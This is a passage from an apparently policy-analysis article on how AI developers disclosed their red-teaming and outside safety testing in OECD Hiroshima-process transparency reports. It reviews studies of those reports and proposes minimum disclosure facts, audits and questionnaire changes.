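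| 6. Listed risks | Linked only | Concrete, in part | Concrete, in part | Concrete, in part |
| 7. Documentation and mitigation | Linked only | Concrete | Concrete, in part | Concrete |
| 8. Published results | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only |

If Anthropic's linked pages counted, five of its eight marks would be at least partly concrete. The other three companies have 24 marks in total, and 18 of those are at least partly concrete.

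All three are specific about their methods and checkpoints, which a company can describe without revealing anything unflattering. Results are more awkward to disclose, and all four companies referred readers to other documents for them.

Some answers marked concrete still have gaps. OpenAI and Google described their outside testers but didn't say whether they paid these testers or let them publish, and readers need both facts to judge how independent the testing was. None of the four gave a failure rate from red-teaming.

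The companies differ mainly in which part of red-teaming they describe well. OpenAI is specific about outside testers but vague about its own staff, and Microsoft does the reverse. Combining Microsoft's account of its internal teams with Google's account of outside groups would give a fairly full picture, but that picture would not match any single company.

### What the OECD found in 20 reports

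Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito wrote the OECD's September 2025 study of the first 20 reports. They worked from the organisations' own answers and covered all seven sections of the questionnaire, so testing is only one of their subjects.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the study, many organisations reported using red-teaming and AI-assisted tools. Those that develop highly capable models had also set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which draws on the study, adds that some organisations run "purple-team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together.

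According to the ministry's guide, many organisations value the views of outside researchers. Some hire outside testers or compare outside results with their own, while others use no outside body. A few let outside testers into their secure test environments.

Neither the summary nor the guide gives counts for these practices, so "many" of the 20 organisations could mean eight or 18. It doesn't mean all of them, since two of the 20, KDDI and Rakuten, described their tests without mentioning red-teaming.

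The study also found that larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) adds that smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in contracts. Both patterns are plausible, but large companies also have more people to write about their methods, so some of the difference may be in how companies describe what they do.

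In its press release, the OECD (2025) went further and said leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports are good evidence that developers say they take such steps. But the reports mostly leave out results, so they give little evidence of whether the systems have become more robust.

### What researchers in Washington and Tokyo found

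In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology published the broadest study of the first round. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the questionnaire, worked for developers or belonged to civil society groups.

The survey is the weakest of the three sources. The researchers found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers don't represent any wider population. About half the respondents knew of the questionnaire but not in detail, which is low awareness for people who work on AI. This low awareness doesn't affect the researchers' findings from the reports themselves.

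About a third of the reports relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers to earlier answers in the same report. These cross-references can be harmless, as when OpenAI's answer on outside expertise pointed to its full account of testing, but they make individual answers harder to compare across companies. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach.

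Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave metrics such as error rates. Most also did not clearly distinguish practices already in use from those they were planning or trying out. Reporting little about results was therefore common well beyond the four large developers.

Their findings complicate the OECD's point about size. Larger firms with a lot of published material tended to rely on links to it, while smaller organisations answered more directly. A large developer may therefore test more thoroughly than a small one and still disclose less in its report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information" even though they could provide more. Anthropic fits this description well, but Microsoft, which is also under intense scrutiny, filed the longest report.

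The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and that one of its ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. It is fairly critical of how developers answered, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but readers may want to consider these ties when weighing its proposals.

Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at seven Japanese and four American companies in April and May 2025. Their interviews are the best source on how companies wrote their answers. They spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company. The interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised not to attribute their remarks.

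The interviews call for caution for two reasons. The researchers also asked the other eight organisations for interviews, but none of those took place, so nobody from Anthropic explained why its answers were so short. And some companies shared a session because of scheduling problems. People may be less frank about their testing, or about why they withheld something, when a competitor is on the call.

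### A test for boilerplate

Boilerplate is wording so general that it would fit almost any company or model. A sentence is boilerplate if it would be just as true, unchanged, in a similar company's report.

Rakuten's phrase "general security and safety-related tests" could clearly describe other developers' testing as well. Google's claim to test its models "at every layer of the stack" sounds more technical, but Microsoft or Amazon could make the same claim.

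Preferred Networks wrote that it was "considering" red-teaming for its language models. This tells readers something about the company, because Microsoft, which has had an AI red team since 2018, couldn't truthfully say the same. OpenAI's figures of 45 languages and 29 countries are also informative, because they would be false in almost any other report.

Some sentences in the reports could come from only one company but are still uninformative. In one answer, Anthropic refers readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its website without describing any tests. Microsoft reports that PyRIT has 2,000 stars on GitHub, which shows that programmers like the tool but not that Microsoft's products resist attack.

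Readers can also ask whether the company would have written the same sentence if the tests had gone badly. OpenAI would still have had more than 100 testers from 29 countries, and Fujitsu's scanner would still cover 7,700 vulnerabilities, because these figures describe the testing effort rather than its results.

In *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) give two sample answers to each question, a more detailed one and a common one that "could apply to many companies". They drew both from reports filed in April 2025 and ask organisations to adapt them to their own situation. The common answers are a sensible starting point for newcomers, but organisations in a hurry could paste them in unchanged as boilerplate.

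### Why so many answers stay general

Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not exactly what it does. This explains the missing results quite well, because question 3a asks only whether a company's public documents contain them. It explains the answers to question 1c less well, because there the OECD asks organisations to "describe how" they test. OpenAI answered that same question in about 300 words and Anthropic answered it in one sentence.

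A second cause is that the reports' audience is unclear. Ema and colleagues identified five possible audiences, from international bodies to the company's own staff. Someone writing for all five will be tempted to choose sentences that suit everybody.

Competition may also discourage companies from publishing comparable figures. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies resist such figures because they could expose gaps in their practices. If one developer reports that 4% of attacks on its model succeeded and its rivals report nothing, a newspaper can write only about the 4%, even if the rivals' models are worse. This is a good reason for a company not to publish first, but there is little direct evidence of how often it affects companies' decisions, since few employees would admit to it in an interview.

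Reuse of existing text is probably the main explanation. In the handbook, Koichi Takagi of KDDI describes giving the questionnaire to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked them. Microsoft's team drew on its Frontier Governance Framework, its annual transparency report and its internal standard for responsible AI, then revised the text repeatedly with legal, technical and policy staff.

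Public text is quick to use and raises no new confidentiality concerns, but a report made from it can't contain much that the company hasn't already published. If KDDI had never disclosed how many attacks on its systems succeeded, an AI model working from public sources couldn't have found the number.

### What companies disclose when the questions are specific

Some of the missing facts appeared elsewhere within months. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an indicator of how eight AI companies arrange outside testing, using the companies' survey answers and public documents. Five of the eight had disclosed something:

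| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Can testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Versions from before release | Not given | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Freely on the released model, with approval on earlier tests |
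| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Safety filters switched off | Three to five weeks | Not given |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | A version without safety training or filters | Not given | Freely, after release |

Access matters because a tester who can use only the filtered version of a model may learn that the filters work but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them. A tester with a version that lacks safety training can examine the underlying ability directly.

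Google DeepMind also disclosed that it pays its outside testers for their time. The testers choose their own methods, as Google had told the OECD about Gemini 1.5, but according to the indicator, Google's own experts rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. The testers therefore have a lot of freedom in looking for problems but less say in how serious the company considers them, which makes them less independent than they appear from the OECD report alone.

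OpenAI disclosed that its outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. xAI and Z.ai said that theirs ended before that point. A late outside test can still protect the public, but it does less to protect the company from a model that its staff already use.

The companies supplied much of the indicator's information, and its figures for access and time show the most that any tester received, so others may have had much less. The indicator includes no failure rates and doesn't cover Microsoft. The institute found no disclosures from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The tested models are also newer than most of those in the OECD reports, so practices may have changed in the meantime.

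Even so, it suggests that secrecy wasn't the main reason for the gaps in OpenAI's and Google's reports. Both companies could describe their testers' access and time once somebody asked. The institute's safety grades may also have encouraged them to answer.

In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute got this information by asking companies to choose the option that best described the limits on how many requests outside testers could send. A tick box can therefore produce a useful answer if the options are specific enough. For example, "two to three weeks" is far more informative than "independent third-party red teaming" and takes no more time to select.

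The institute organised the indicator around the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. A company that follows the code will therefore already have many of these facts on file.

### Minimum content and numbers

Bogen and colleagues propose setting minimum expectations, or adding questions that draw out detail where answers tend to be vague. They also want the OECD to publish short examples of good answers. They say companies should answer within the report, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and explain what each link contains.

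For red-teaming, a reasonable minimum would be five facts:

- how many people tested the system, and for how many hours;
- which version they tested, and with which safeguards switched on;
- whether any of them came from outside, and who paid them;
- whether the outsiders could publish their findings;
- how many serious problems they found, and how many the company fixed before release.

None of these facts requires a new test. A company that red-teams seriously should already have the answers, and a company without them could say so. Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail may discourage participation, particularly by smaller companies, but this objection is weaker for a list of five facts than for a list of 50.

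They also suggest quantitative measures to make reports easier to compare. Measures of effort, such as hours, are fairly easy to interpret, but failure rates are harder. Suppose company A reports that 1% of 10,000 attacks succeeded, and company B reports 20% of 50. If a program generated A's attacks by rewording a few old attacks, while specialists spent a week on each of B's, B may well have the safer model.

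Failure rates are more useful for comparing a model with its own earlier version. If ten of 50 attacks succeed before a fix and only one of the same 50 succeeds afterwards, the fix has probably helped, at least against those attacks. A company that reports both numbers should also describe the attacks in general terms, so that readers can tell whether the test was hard.

### Audits, plans and dates

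Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report someone independent has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues would rather handle audits outside the OECD's scheme. The two positions are compatible, because a company could disclose an audit that it commissioned for another purpose. If nobody outside the company has checked a section, the company could say so, which would be easy and useful to readers.

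The easiest way to improve the reports is to separate current practice from plans. In the handbook, Ema and colleagues advise organisations to label each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented, and to give a short timetable for what is missing. With those labels, readers could have told whether Preferred Networks had already red-teamed its language model or only intended to. The drawback is that admitting a measure is not yet implemented looks worse than writing "we take a comprehensive approach", but organisations would find it much harder to be vague if they all had to choose a label.

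An annual report can also go out of date quickly. Bogen and colleagues suggest linking updates to events, such as a large jump in a model's abilities or a serious incident. For a developer that releases several models a year, this would be much more informative than updating on a fixed date, though also more work. As a compromise, developers could keep the annual report and add a paragraph on testing after each major release.

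In November 2025 the handbook also pointed out that readers could no longer see an old report once an organisation had updated it. The OECD now lists reports from both 2025 and 2026. The handbook's other suggestion, a field for what has changed since the last report, would save readers from comparing the old and new reports line by line.

### Whether anyone should score the reports

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria with a sample ranking of reports. Some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, organisations that filed reports feared that ranking would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part.

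The companies' objection has some merit, even though they have an obvious interest in avoiding a bad grade. Ema and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. If a scheme awarded points for the number of red-teamers, a company could invite 500 people for an hour each and outscore one that had ten specialists work for a month. By November 2025 the researchers were telling readers of their handbook that the reports were not meant for scoring or ranking.

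There is also a strong case for comparing the reports in some way. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with good practices gains little from reporting if readers can't distinguish it from a company with poor ones. Without comparison, a thorough answer takes longer to write than a boilerplate one but brings the company roughly the same benefit.

Comparing answers to individual questions avoids the worst of both problems. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter reports by an organisation's size, type and subject. A hospital could then compare every developer's answer about outside testing and decide which facts matter to it, without relying on a total score that mixes red-teaming with watermarks and staff training. Because all the reports are public, others can rank them even if the OECD doesn't.

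### Giving companies a reason to say more

Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped shape the questionnaire had filed a report by the time of the Brookings study. If even these organisations need more encouragement, others are unlikely to report out of goodwill alone.

Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large buyers treat "meaningful" reports as an advantage when they choose suppliers, partners or projects to fund. Customers may already care about reporting. Kenta Oono, then at Preferred Networks, says in the handbook that it helped the company earn clients' trust and gave its sales teams clear material on governance.

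The difficulty is deciding what counts as "meaningful". If buyers checked only whether a report exists, they would treat Anthropic's ten pages of links and OpenAI's full answers as equal, and companies would have a reason to file as little as possible. But judging a report's quality means scoring it, which participants opposed.

A buyer can avoid much of this by asking for particular facts. A government department buying a chatbot for benefit claims could ask who red-teamed the system in the languages its claimants speak, and prefer suppliers that answer in their public reports. It would be judging whether the product suits its needs rather than grading the company. It probably should not require these reports, so that a small supplier that has never heard of the Hiroshima process can still compete.

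### Would more detail help attackers or drive away small firms?

Facts about the testers, such as their hours and pay, would rarely help an attacker, but companies need to take more care with test results. If a company reports that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests about explosives but only 80% of those about malicious software, a criminal learns that requests about malicious software are more likely to work. The company could wait to publish the figures until it has fixed the weakness, or combine the categories into one total. It should keep the exact wording of successful attacks out of the report and share it privately with other developers and governments, as the G7 code encourages. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4o's voice imitation shows that developers can explain a flaw without giving instructions for exploiting it.

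The worry about small firms is more justified, because they have fewer people to fill in forms. Firms that build on someone else's model also find some questions hard to answer, because their supplier has the information. But Bogen and colleagues found that many smaller developers answered in detail about risk assessment and testing and said much less about governance. So questions about red-teaming may be among the easier ones for them.

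Audits would be a heavier burden because they cost money, while testers can record their hours for free. The OECD could ask only model developers about access to models without safeguards. Bogen and colleagues also suggest a separate, lighter form for organisations that struggle with the main one, which would avoid lowering expectations for the largest developers.

### Which proposals version 2.0 adopted

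The OECD launched version 2.0 four months after the Brookings study. It is hard to tell whose suggestions the OECD followed, because organisations in the first round had already asked for several of the changes the study suggested. In the handbook, for example, Microsoft staff proposed separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and version 2.0 uses the same three roles.

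| Proposal | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Questions suited to an organisation's role | Adopted |
| A mix of fixed and open answers | Adopted |
| Who decides on a release, and on what evidence | Adopted |
| Shared definitions | In part: several terms, but not "independent" |
| Explained links | In part: links to published results, but no explanation of them |
| Numbers | In part: space to name metrics, but no request for their values |
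| Practice separated from plans | In part: for AI agents and for telling users about AI, but not for red-teaming |
| What an independent auditor checked | No question in the sections on testing and governance |
| Updates after major changes | Not adopted: the OECD still invites annual updates |
| Scores or rankings | Not adopted |

The OECD mostly adopted the changes that make the form easier to fill in and did less to make the answers more informative, which fits the new form's focus on smaller organisations. The main exception is the question about release decisions.

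Some of the remaining changes would be small. The OECD already offers a "Not currently implemented" box for controls on AI agents, and it could add the same box under red-teaming. At the end of the transparency section, it also invites organisations to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. It could add a similar optional question about the hours people spend trying to break the organisation's systems.
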